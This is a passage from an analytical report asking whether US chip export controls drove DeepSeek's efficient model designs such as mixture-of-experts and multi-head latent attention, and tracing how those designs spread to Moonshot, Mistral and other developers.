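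If a developer with free access to chips arrived at a design independently, the controls were not necessary for it. Whether the controls hastened a design is harder to test, because that requires an estimate of when it would have appeared without them. A developer's own explanation may be enough to show that the controls influenced a design's details.

Public debate has mostly been about strong versions of the argument. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* describes efficient Chinese training methods as a direct result of the controls and concludes that "scarcity fosters innovation". The law professor Angela Zhang made nearly the same argument, which Gregory Allen quotes and disputes in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think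 tank.

### What economic theory predicts

Economists call the mechanism behind these claims induced innovation. John Hicks proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes expensive compared with the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If farm wages rise, for example, engineers have more reason to invent harvesting machines. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm gains from any invention that lowers its total costs, whichever input it saves. An AI developer wants cheaper training whether chips are scarce or plentiful, so scarcity alone doesn't explain why its engineers would try to save chips in particular.

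Daron Acemoglu gave the idea a firmer basis in *Directed Technical Change* (2002) by modelling what inventors earn. In his model, scarcity has two opposite effects. It raises the price of whatever the scarce input produces, so an invention that stretches that input becomes more valuable. It also shrinks the market for the invention, because there is less of the input to use it with. The outcome depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. Applied to chips (C) and researchers (R), the simplest version of the model gives:

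A_C / A_R ∝ (C / R)^(σ − 1)

A_C and A_R measure how productive technology makes each chip and each researcher, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the number of chips per researcher falls to a quarter of its earlier level. If σ is 0.5, chips and researchers replace each other poorly, and inventors eventually double the ratio A_C/A_R. If σ is 2, the ratio falls to a quarter of its earlier level, because the market for technology that makes chips more productive shrinks and inventors work on it less.

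Chips and researchers are probably poor substitutes for each other, since no number of engineers can train a large model without chips. If so, the theory predicts that Chinese developers would begin to save computation after October 2022, and that those with the fewest chips would save the most. It also predicts that developers with H800s would reduce the traffic between chips, while those with H20s would reduce arithmetic and use memory freely.

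This simple model leaves out the fact that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A shortage therefore increases the reward for a chip-saving invention but also makes it harder to find one.

### What Liang Wenfeng has said about scarce chips

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, gave an interview to a Chinese publication in July 2024, two months after the company introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA). In ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, he said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money because money had never been its problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Asked why DeepSeek worked on model structure when most Chinese companies copied Meta's Llama, Liang answered that DeepSeek was aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, and needed new structures to get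 stronger models out of limited resources.

Liang didn't connect the two answers, although together they sound like a clear case of induced innovation. He said new model structures were needed because of a gap in know-how. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of their model structures and training methods, and twice as much again because their models learned less from their data, for a total of four times as much. DeepSeek was trying to close that gap. If he was right, foreign laboratories with plenty of chips were already more efficient than Chinese ones with fewer, which makes it hard to argue that scarcity was the main source of efficiency.

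Allen attributes a similar figure, two to four times, to Liang and explains it as the penalty for training on H800s instead of H100s. Liang mentioned neither chip when he explained the gap in the July 2024 interview.

A later statement by Liang, if genuine, addresses the question more directly. In May 2026 he spoke to investors for about four hours, and a transcript soon circulated in China. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial website, published it with a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg had not verified the posts about the transcript, but sources said Liang's frustration over online reports of his remarks was one reason DeepSeek suspended a new funding round. The minutes that Yicai Global saw also match the transcript on one central point, that computing resources are the biggest gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals.

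In the transcript, Liang gives several reasons why DeepSeek cares so much about efficiency. One is that its employees want ordinary people to be able to afford the models. He says commercial companies have little reason to pursue efficiency, because lower costs lead to lower prices and less revenue. His other reasons involve chips. He wants the models to be affordable in a country short of computing power and to run on Chinese chips. A more efficient design also lets DeepSeek train a larger model on the chips it has, while a big company can add more chips.

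Liang says DeepSeek sets the size of its models by the chips it owns, not by the size it thinks sufficient. He puts the largest models abroad at about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones at tens of billions. To train a model as large as the foreign ones, DeepSeek would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting those needed for research.

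The shortage of chips therefore explains why DeepSeek's models have so few active parameters, but not why they are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Liang seems to think the largest foreign models are MoE models too, since he gives figures for their active parameters, which would make little sense for dense models.

He says Chinese chips would have difficulty replacing Nvidia's in a normal market where DeepSeek could buy Nvidia's products. Because nobody can buy enough Nvidia chips, everyone has to make Chinese ones work. DeepSeek's main contribution is a compiler for TileLang, a programming language in which engineers can rewrite the basic operations that Nvidia's own software provides. If the transcript is accurate, the controls gave DeepSeek a strong reason to do this work, but the work changes the software a model runs on, not the model's architecture.

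### The visit to 14 laboratories

Other Chinese developers also report a shortage. Azeem Azhar, founder of the newsletter Exponential View, and his colleague Hannah Petrovic spent a week visiting 14 AI and robotics laboratories in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai with a group of American writers and researchers. In May 2026, Huxiu published their account in Chinese as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本*, whose title compares Chinese AI to Toyota's rise against Detroit. In every meeting, they heard that the laboratory lacked computing power, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models.

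Azhar and Petrovic estimate that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of computing power as scaling laws predict. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data. They give the best performance a developer can expect from a given amount of computing power.

Azhar and Petrovic estimate that the computing power available for training in China at the end of 2025 was close to the American level of mid-2023. The American AI industry had three times as much usable computing power as the Chinese one in 2023, and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. At the end of 2025, Chinese laboratories had about as much in total as American ones had two years earlier, but less of it was free for training. China used roughly half of its computing power to serve customers, while American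 companies in 2023 had used most of theirs for training.

If capability depended only on computing power, Chinese models would be at least two years behind. DeepSeek estimates the actual gap at three to six months, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimates it at eight months. Azhar and Petrovic attribute the smaller gap to efficiency. They equate a four- to sevenfold efficiency gain with two to three years of growth in computing power, which implies that computing power roughly doubles each year.

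This method counts any gain not explained by the number of chips as efficiency, including ordinary progress. The scaling law in the estimate assumes that training methods stay the same, but they improve everywhere. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a laboratory with mid-2023 chips and late-2025 methods would use computing power about 16 times as efficiently as one with mid-2023 methods. A gain of four to seven times over that mid-2023 baseline would be unremarkable.

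The figure is more impressive if it compares Chinese models with the American models they match six to eight months later. Ordinary progress over that time would give Chinese developers roughly a factor of 2, so causes specific to China would account for the remaining factor of 2 to 3.5.

One such cause is distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the computation needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using its model this way. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls distillation a likely but only partial explanation for how Chinese laboratories nearly match American ones with less computing power. Distillation is separate from mixture-of-experts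 and compressed attention, and it could account for much of the remaining factor.

The visitors attribute Chinese efficiency partly to scarcity, but they also emphasise intense competition between laboratories and a habit of publishing methods that rivals then adopt. Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Ant Group, for example, have all used MLA in their models. Several laboratories accept a change to a model only if it improves efficiency by at least 20 per cent. War on the Rocks describes price wars that have destroyed profit margins across Chinese AI. Companies in a price war would need to keep costs low even without export controls.

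Money also limits how many chips Chinese developers can buy. Azhar and Petrovic report that Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, while American ones raised 23 times as much, $285 billion. In written testimony to the US House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan attributed the shortage of computing power to both the controls and limited capital, as Liang did in the investor transcript. Many Chinese start-ups would have had to economise even without the controls. DeepSeek is a partial exception, since Liang said in 2024 that it had enough money.

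### What DeepSeek had before the rules

DeepSeek's history doesn't fit neatly with the idea that its efficiency began with the controls. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang co-founded in 2015 and that used AI to trade shares. High-Flyer had 100 graphics chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fund invested in 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s in 2021, before any restrictions. According to Allen, only four other Chinese companies had that many, all of them large technology companies.

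High-Flyer was also very focused on efficiency before the controls. Some of its business was high-frequency trading, in which firms try to react to news a few billionths of a second before their rivals. Allen argues that this explains much of DeepSeek's skill, and reports that American AI laboratories also recruit engineers from such firms. He acknowledges that High-Flyer worked more on reducing delay, which is different from training a large model with fewer operations. But both require engineers who know the hardware well and can reorganise how a data centre works.

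Chips were still fairly easy to buy when DeepSeek began work in 2023. The A800 and H800 remained on sale until that autumn, and Allen cites reporting that they were so good that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. DeepSeek published its fine-grained MoE design in January 2024, so its engineers probably did much of the work while Chinese companies could legally buy chips with the arithmetic speed of an H100.

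The number of chips DeepSeek had afterwards is uncertain. Patel and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. But according to the investor transcript, DeepSeek had about 20,000 H-series equivalents in May 2026, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If the transcript is genuine, either the earlier estimate was far too high or High-Flyer, which shares chips with DeepSeek, was using a large part of them. In either case, DeepSeek would have had far fewer chips to use in 2024 and 2025 than many American commentators assumed.

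Liang didn't mention a chip shortage when he described how MLA began. In the 2024 interview, he said a young researcher had reviewed the main trends in the development of attention and then thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team, which spent months making the idea work. Patel and colleagues also stress how much staff time and chip time this took. Liang said anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without approval, so the company evidently had enough chips for researchers to try uncertain ideas.

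That account explains where the idea came from, but not why DeepSeek backed it. Liang said that the company's managers assign resources to an idea once it shows potential. A method that greatly reduces memory use appeals to anyone, but perhaps more to a company that can't easily buy more chips. A chip shortage could have sped up MLA's development by affecting which ideas DeepSeek chose to pursue, although Liang didn't say that it had.

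Other developers' choices are stronger evidence that the controls were not necessary for these designs. Google and Mistral built MoE models with unrestricted access to chips, and Google's researchers had begun to shrink the KV cache by 2019. Some Chinese companies subject to the controls also kept conventional designs. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, released in September 2024, was a dense model with grouped-query attention, much like Llama, although DeepSeek had published its MoE design eight months earlier and MLA four months earlier.

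Alibaba was short of chips too. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of the Qwen team, said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power. Alibaba moved to a large open-weight MoE model in 2025, so it may just have been slow to respond to the shortage. But by then DeepSeek-V3 had shown how well the design worked, which gave Alibaba a good reason to switch regardless of the controls.

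### Was DeepSeek ahead of the trend?

If the controls greatly hastened DeepSeek's designs, its models should have been cheaper than expected from the normal pace of progress. Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, that they were not. Amodei heads Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and wrote the essay to defend the controls.

He compared DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months earlier. Amodei guessed that better methods and hardware reduce the cost of training a model of given quality by a factor of about 4 each year. After nine to twelve months, a model as good as Sonnet should therefore cost a third or a quarter as much. He also considered V3 a weaker model and estimated that Sonnet's quality would take about twice as much computation. Multiplying the two factors gives:

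4 × 2 = 8

By this reckoning, V3 would have been on trend if it had cost an eighth as much to train as Sonnet. Amodei said that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and DeepSeek said that V3 had cost about $5.6 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost a little under a fifth as much. Amodei concluded that V3 was on trend at best.

His result depends on the rate of progress. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate, the expected saving would be about threefold, including the allowance for V3's lower quality, and V3 would be clearly ahead of the trend. At the factor of 3 that Barnett cites, the expected saving is between 4.6-fold and 6-fold, close to the actual figure. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, gives a similar rate. It reports that the computation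 needed for the same performance has halved every eight months for 12 years, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year.

The more recent estimates of progress therefore suggest that V3 was roughly as cheap as one should have expected. This is evidence against a large acceleration, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The trend combines the work of many developers, and nobody knows how DeepSeek would have compared with it if the company could have bought any chip it wanted. The trend also doesn't show which designs will produce the next saving.

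Allen accepts a limited version of the causal claim. He writes that Chinese companies prioritized efficiency, especially methods that suited the H800, because this was the most attractive research open to them. But he objects that American laboratories were also working on efficiency and had strong financial reasons to do so. Nvidia could not meet demand for AI chips anywhere after 2022, so even American developers had to make good use of the chips they could get.

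His concession fits the way DeepSeek divided training among its chips better than it fits fine-grained MoE and MLA. Under induced innovation, designs would mainly save the resource the H800 lacked, which was bandwidth between chips, and neither of those two does that.

### Scarcity also limits experiments

Lin and Heim argue that a shortage of chips hinders research even if it pushes companies towards efficiency. AI developers try many ideas that fail before they find one that works, and each attempt uses chips. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and has less chance to apply a discovery in a large model. They write that if a lack of computing power really led to better innovation, small start-ups would lead the field, not companies that have invested over $500 million in chips.

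Epoch AI similarly thinks that companies with plenty of chips probably innovate faster. AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, and those with the most chips produced many of the major advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI also considers a good argument for the opposite view. A developer with few chips may be more willing to try a risky idea that could save a great deal of computation, while one with an enormous training run tends to keep to proven methods because a failure would waste much more computing power.

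Liang's remarks to investors support this. According to the transcript, he said that having few chips limits how many experiments DeepSeek's researchers can run and holds back their development as researchers. Lin Junyang similarly said that Alibaba's American rivals can train more experimental models because they have more computing power.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to measure how much computing power such innovations need. He listed 36 behind the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and, where possible, the combined speed of the chips. Nine needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could test them without training a whole model.

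He then found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Capping total operations at the amount OpenAI used in 2019 to train GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, would also have ruled out about half. Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow the development of new algorithms in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware.

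DeepSeek's two main designs are among the exceptions. Of the 36 innovations, MLA took the third-most operations, and DeepSeekMoE, the company's fine-grained MoE design, took the fifth-most. The table shows how long the published experiments would take on eight H100s and on High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed for 16-bit numbers.

| Innovation | Operations (FLOP) | On 8 H100s | On 10,000 A100s |
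|---|---|---|---|
| The original transformer | 4.00 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours | 32 seconds |
| Grouped-query attention | 1.91 × 10²¹ | 7 days | 26 minutes |
| DeepSeek's bias method for balancing experts | 2.76 × 10²¹ | 10 days | 37 minutes |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1.19 × 10²³ | 1.2 years | 26 hours |
| MLA | 1.56 × 10²³ | 1.6 years | 35 hours |

A much tighter restriction might have delayed DeepSeekMoE and MLA, which came from a company with a large supply of chips. DeepSeek could have run the published experiments for both designs in about two and a half days on chips that High-Flyer bought before the controls. A laboratory with eight H100s could hardly have developed either design, since each would have kept all its chips busy for more than a year. These figures leave out failed attempts, so DeepSeek needed more computing time in practice.

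The result for eight H100s is also weak evidence about DeepSeek, because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for none of the five that DeepSeek developed itself.

Barnett describes several other limits. His totals are a lower bound on what researchers used, since they include only published experiments. The inventions could have required less than these totals, because researchers with fewer chips might have worked more economically. He counts only the paper that introduced an innovation, leaving out earlier research and later tests at larger scale. He also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and all innovations in post-training.

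The number of operations in such experiments has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and hardware speed by a factor of about 2.1. If these trends continue, half of the innovations in 2028 will need roughly 1,000 H100s or more. Limits that made little difference to past innovations could then begin to slow new ones.

Barnett studied a period when leading laboratories had plenty of computing power, which is the most important limit on using his work to judge causation. He expects that researchers under a strict cap would run smaller experiments, give up sooner on unpromising ones and perhaps concentrate on inventions that need less computation. His data on the resources that inventions used can't show which inventions scarcity would have encouraged.

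### How strongly the controls explain each design

The controls were not necessary for mixture-of-experts in general or for attention with a smaller cache, because developers with free access to chips had both before DeepSeek did. Krajewski and colleagues in Warsaw also studied small experts at about the same time as DeepSeek. The case that MLA would have appeared without the controls is weaker, because no outside group is known to have invented it independently. That case rests on Liang's account of the idea and on the fact that Nvidia didn't reduce the H800's memory. The controls may have hastened both of DeepSeek's main designs by making efficiency more valuable to the company, but neither Liang's statements nor the cost of V3 shows that they did.

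In the table, "strong" means a developer linked the choice to a limit the controls created and would probably have chosen differently without that limit. "Moderate" means the controls were one of several causes. "Weak" means developers with unrestricted chips had much the same reason to make the same choice.

| Design or choice | Attribution to the controls | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in V3's training | Strong | DeepSeek's engineers named the H800's slower NVLink as the reason |
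| Software for running models on Ascend | Strong | Liang said Chinese chips would struggle to replace Nvidia's in a normal market |
| Small number of active parameters | Moderate | Liang said DeepSeek sizes its models to its chips, but limited capital also contributes to the shortage |
| DualPipe, which overlaps communication and calculation | Moderate | Slow NVLink made it more useful, but traffic between servers would also have slowed H100s |
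| Huawei's grouped experts and model dimensions | Moderate | Huawei fitted them to Ascend, but uneven load affects all chips and the best dimensions changed little |
| Node-limited routing | Weak | It relieves InfiniBand, which the H800 and H100 share |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | Weak | It saves computing power on the H100 as well |
| Fine-grained mixture-of-experts | Weak | Unrestricted developers were moving the same way, and the design adds traffic on chips with slow links |
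| Multi-head latent attention | Weak | Liang traced it to a researcher's interest in attention, and the H800 had as much memory as the H100 |
| Sparse attention and V4's merged cache | Weak | DeepSeek's engineers cited the demand for longer texts, which developers everywhere face |

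## How far have the designs spread outside China?

DeepSeek published its designs in enough detail for others to copy them, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI have done so openly. The designs have spread unevenly outside China. Mistral Large 3, a French model, has almost the same structure as DeepSeek-V3. Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss also use mixture-of-experts (MoE), but not multi-head latent attention (MLA).

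### What counts as spread

Two models can resemble each other because their developers read the same earlier papers, such as Google's on mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. An American model with many experts may therefore have been designed without any influence from DeepSeek.

Borrowing is certain only if the developer names the source, but matching numbers can make it very likely. A model's configuration file lists its dimensions, and many of them have no single correct value. MLA in DeepSeek-V3, for example, stores 512 numbers for content and 64 for position. Engineers who invented their own compressed cache could have chosen 384 and 32, so if another model has exactly DeepSeek's numbers, its developer probably took them from DeepSeek. Reused code is also evidence of borrowing, because software written for DeepSeek-V3 can run another model without major changes only if the two have nearly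 the same structure.

Download figures measure how popular Chinese models are, not how far their designs have spread. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, at 41 per cent over the past year. Many people download Alibaba's Qwen models, and some of these, such as Qwen2.5 72B, are dense and use grouped-query attention. A company that adapts one of those is using a Chinese model but neither of DeepSeek's main designs.

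### Who has adopted what

The table uses the developers' technical reports, announcements and configuration files. The last column shows whether the developer credits DeepSeek for part of the architecture.

| Model | Developer | Total and active parameters | Ordinary experts per MoE layer | Shared experts | Attention | Credit to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (for comparison) | DeepSeek, China | 671 and 37 billion | 256, of which a token uses 8 | 1 | MLA, 128 heads | |
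| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, China | 1,040 and 32 billion | 384, of which a token uses 8 | 1 | MLA, 64 heads | Yes, for the overall design |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu, China | 744 and 40 billion | 256, of which a token uses 8 | 1 | MLA with DeepSeek's sparse attention | Yes, for sparse attention |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | 675 and 41 billion | 128, of which a token uses 4 | 1 | MLA, 128 heads | No, but the configuration matches |
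| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, United States | 400 and 17 billion | 128, of which a token uses 1 | 1 | Grouped-query | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | 117 and 5 billion | 128, of which a token uses 4 | None | Grouped-query, with a short window in half the layers | No |

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the model's design as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot added more experts because its experiments showed that a larger pool improved the model without increasing computation. It also halved the number of attention heads, from 128 to 64. Keeping all 128 would have increased inference computation by 83 per cent on a text of 128,000 tokens, while the extra heads lowered the loss by only about 1 per cent.

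Moonshot dropped node-limited routing, DeepSeek's rule that a token may use experts on at most four servers. K2's configuration puts all the experts in a single group, which turns the rule off. Moonshot also trained on H800s, so another developer with the same restricted chip could evidently do without the rule.

Mistral Large 3 is the best evidence that the designs have spread outside China. It has 61 layers, represents each token by 7,168 numbers and stores 512 + 64 numbers per token in the cache, the same values as DeepSeek-V3. *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) does not credit DeepSeek, but Mistral is very unlikely to have chosen so many identical values independently. The main difference is that Mistral Large 3 has half as many experts, each twice as wide, which by DeepSeek's formula doubles the computation available to hide each byte of traffic.

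Mistral trained the model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which it could buy freely. It still chose to use DeepSeek's architecture, which supports the view that the architecture's advantages don't depend on a restricted chip.

The evidence that Llama 4 drew on DeepSeek's designs is much weaker. Meta released the model in April 2025, a little over three months after V3, and gave it a shared expert, but shared experts predate DeepSeek's models. Unlike V3, Llama 4 sends each token to only one ordinary expert, as Google's Switch did, and in the Maverick version only every second layer has experts.

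OpenAI's gpt-oss has fairly small experts but no shared one, and it keeps its cache small with an alternative to MLA. In half of its 36 layers, each token reads only the latest 128 tokens. The other 18 layers store eight keys and eight values of 64 numbers each for each token. At two bytes per number, the cache therefore grows by 18 × 16 × 64 × 2 = 36,864 bytes per token. That is about half of DeepSeek-V3's 70,272 bytes, although gpt-oss is a much smaller model.

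At least one American developer credits DeepSeek directly. When Arcee AI, a small company, introduced its Trinity models in December 2025, it wrote that their MoE layers follow DeepSeek's design, with fine-grained experts and a shared expert. Those models don't use MLA either.

It takes the same kind of detail to judge whether newer models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo borrow from DeepSeek. Xinhua describes K3 as a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but its size and that general design, which dozens of developers now use, don't show that it did.

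### The closed American models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose enough about their closed models for outsiders to judge whether those models use any of DeepSeek's designs. Google has said that its Gemini models use MoE, but it hasn't said how large the experts are or how the attention layers store earlier tokens.

There is better evidence for the spread of a training method. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average, whereas the usual method trains a second model to estimate what score to expect. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Meta's researchers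 built on GRPO in their Code World Model, and that Jerry Tworek, then a research lead at OpenAI, said GRPO had accelerated reinforcement learning research at most American laboratories.

Patents are weak evidence of how far the designs have spread. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) searched research papers and US patents for the names of language models. American researchers, including those at companies, often mentioned Chinese models in their papers. In the patents, Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appeared frequently, but Qwen and DeepSeek almost never did. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal review and political caution keep Chinese names out of patents, so commercial use is probably greater than the patents suggest. Mentions of a model's name also can't show whether a company copied its architecture.

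### How the designs travel

Releasing a model's weights openly also spreads its design. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek-V3 gets code that shows how its layers fit together and a file that lists its dimensions. People who train the model further for their own purposes keep its architecture, usually without thinking about it. Jin and colleagues found that the best of these adapted models repeatedly matched or beat the original releases of the same size on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models.

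Detailed papers let developers build new models of the same kind. DeepSeek's reports give its models' dimensions and training settings and explain many of its choices, and Moonshot published a similar report with K3. Hugging Face describes similar openness at other Chinese companies. Moonshot, for instance, published Mooncake, a system that processes prompts and writes answers on separate groups of chips, and ByteDance released a widely used library for reinforcement learning.

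DeepSeek also released code that would take a skilled team months to write. In February 2025 it published three libraries that had served its own models:

- DeepEP sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts and collects the results.
- DeepGEMM multiplies tables of 8-bit numbers and applies the separate scaling factors that DeepSeek's training method needs.
- FlashMLA runs MLA efficiently on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

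A company's use of DeepEP is weak evidence that its model resembles DeepSeek-V3, because DeepEP also works with experts of the company's own design. FlashMLA, by contrast, is of little use without MLA.

The programs that operators use to run models make copying an existing design more attractive. After volunteers and companies had added MLA to vLLM, a new model with the same structure could run there almost at once, while a developer with an unusual design had to write and test the support first. K2's configuration file lists DeepSeek-V3 as the model's architecture, and the vLLM code for Mistral Large 3 extends the code for DeepSeek-V3. Reusing a supported design can save a developer outside China a good deal of work, whatever MLA's other merits.

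Developers can adopt MLA without training a new model by converting an existing grouped-query model. *TransMLA* and *MLAfication* both describe methods for doing this. Conversion seems to have played only a minor part in MLA's spread so far, since simpler changes can speed up a small model about as much.

### How chipmakers responded

Chipmakers quickly adapted their software to DeepSeek's models. Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, to demonstrate its newest chips in March 2025, and its American rival AMD added MLA to its own software library. Hugging Face reports that the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow was running R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips within a couple of weeks of the model's release. When DeepSeek released the experimental version of V3.2, Huawei and its competitor Cambricon supported it from the first day.

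The effect of Chinese model designs on chips is harder to show. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips by NVLink, which suits models with many experts because the tokens don't have to cross a slower network. But Nvidia announced it in March 2024, nine months before DeepSeek-V3 was released, and Google and Mistral were already using mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs by then.

Chinese chipmakers have worked more closely with DeepSeek. DeepSeek wrote in its V3.1 documentation that the model's 8-bit number format was meant for the coming generation of Chinese chips. Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), an analyst's commentary, cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Huawei are designing future AI chips together. It also gives measurements that show a specific weakness for Huawei to work on. In the Ascend version of DeepEP, each chip collected results at 347 gigabytes per second when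 8 chips shared the experts, but at only 278 when 128 chips did.

### What DeepSeek took from others

DeepSeek has also borrowed from abroad. To train V4, it switched to Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and colleagues introduced in 2024. An optimizer turns a model's errors in training into corrections to its parameters. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the correction for each parameter separately. Muon corrects a whole table of parameters together and evens out the correction so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. Moonshot's researchers showed in 2025 that the method also works for large models. *DeepSeek-V4* cites both groups and credits Muon with faster and more stable training.

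V4's attention layers use attention sinks. Softmax normally forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. The sink is an extra learned term that absorbs part of this total, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. Xiao and colleagues, at MIT and Meta, described attention sinks in 2023, and OpenAI built a version into gpt-oss before V4 appeared. DeepSeek's models also learn to predict more than one token ahead. *DeepSeek-V4* cites Gloeckle and colleagues, who worked at Meta, for this idea.

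Sometimes DeepSeek changed what it borrowed. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to the numbers that represent the token. Hyper-Connections, a method from the Chinese company ByteDance, keeps several versions of those numbers side by side and mixes them at every layer:

X_next = B · X + C · F(A · X)

X holds the parallel versions. A combines them into one input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes the old versions together. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. For example, if B enlarged the numbers in X by 10 per cent at each layer, they would grow about 300-fold over 60 layers.

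V4 prevents this by requiring that B have no negative entries and that each row and column add up to 1. With two versions, B could have the rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), which mix them without increasing their total. This exchange depended on people publishing their methods, not on which chips each company could buy.

### Did the controls also favour open release?

The designs could spread only because DeepSeek and other Chinese companies published them. Some researchers think the export controls also encouraged companies to publish. Jin and colleagues argue that when a country can't rely on foreign chips or AI services, it gains more from models that anyone can run and modify locally. They compare this with OpenHarmony, an open operating system that Huawei developed after US restrictions cut it off from parts of Android. Hugging Face says sharing also saves scarce computing power, because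 a company can adapt an existing model instead of training its own. DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on the further training that turned V3 into R1.

Jin and colleagues counted forks, the copies that programmers make of public code in order to change it, around major US policy events. Forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra fork every seven weeks. Forks of American projects rose by 0.012, or about one every 83 weeks. The difference was largest around controls on advanced chips. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards compressing models and towards running and adapting them with little computation.

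These are associations, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, and other events happened around the same times. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first chip rule, which made programmers everywhere more interested in language models. DeepSeek's R1 appeared in the same month as the diffusion rule. Forks also measure how much programmers use open code, not why a company decided to publish its model.

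Chinese support for openness predates the chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace it to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 made open-source software part of national digital policy. Before October 2022, the US government was also promoting open-source AI. Meta later released its Llama models openly even though it could buy as many chips as it could afford, so a company can choose to release models openly without facing a chip shortage.

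Developers have also had commercial and personal reasons for publishing their work. Liang Wenfeng said in his July 2024 interview that DeepSeek loses little by publishing, that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that keeping a technology secret gives only a temporary lead. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so free models can bring it customers. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek's success in January 2025 led Chinese companies with closed models to change their strategy. The wish to imitate a successful rival explains the timing of that change at least as well as a chip rule that was more than two years old.

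The controls may have strengthened an existing policy, especially by making locally run models more valuable in China. The evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek would have kept its designs secret without the controls.

### New barriers in 2026

A Department of Homeland Security order dated 24 July 2026 restricts the use of DeepSeek's products in all federal civilian agencies. *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* (Chen, 2026) reported the order on 19 October, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register the next day. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the notice, agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. They can ask for exceptions, and the order does not apply to national security systems.

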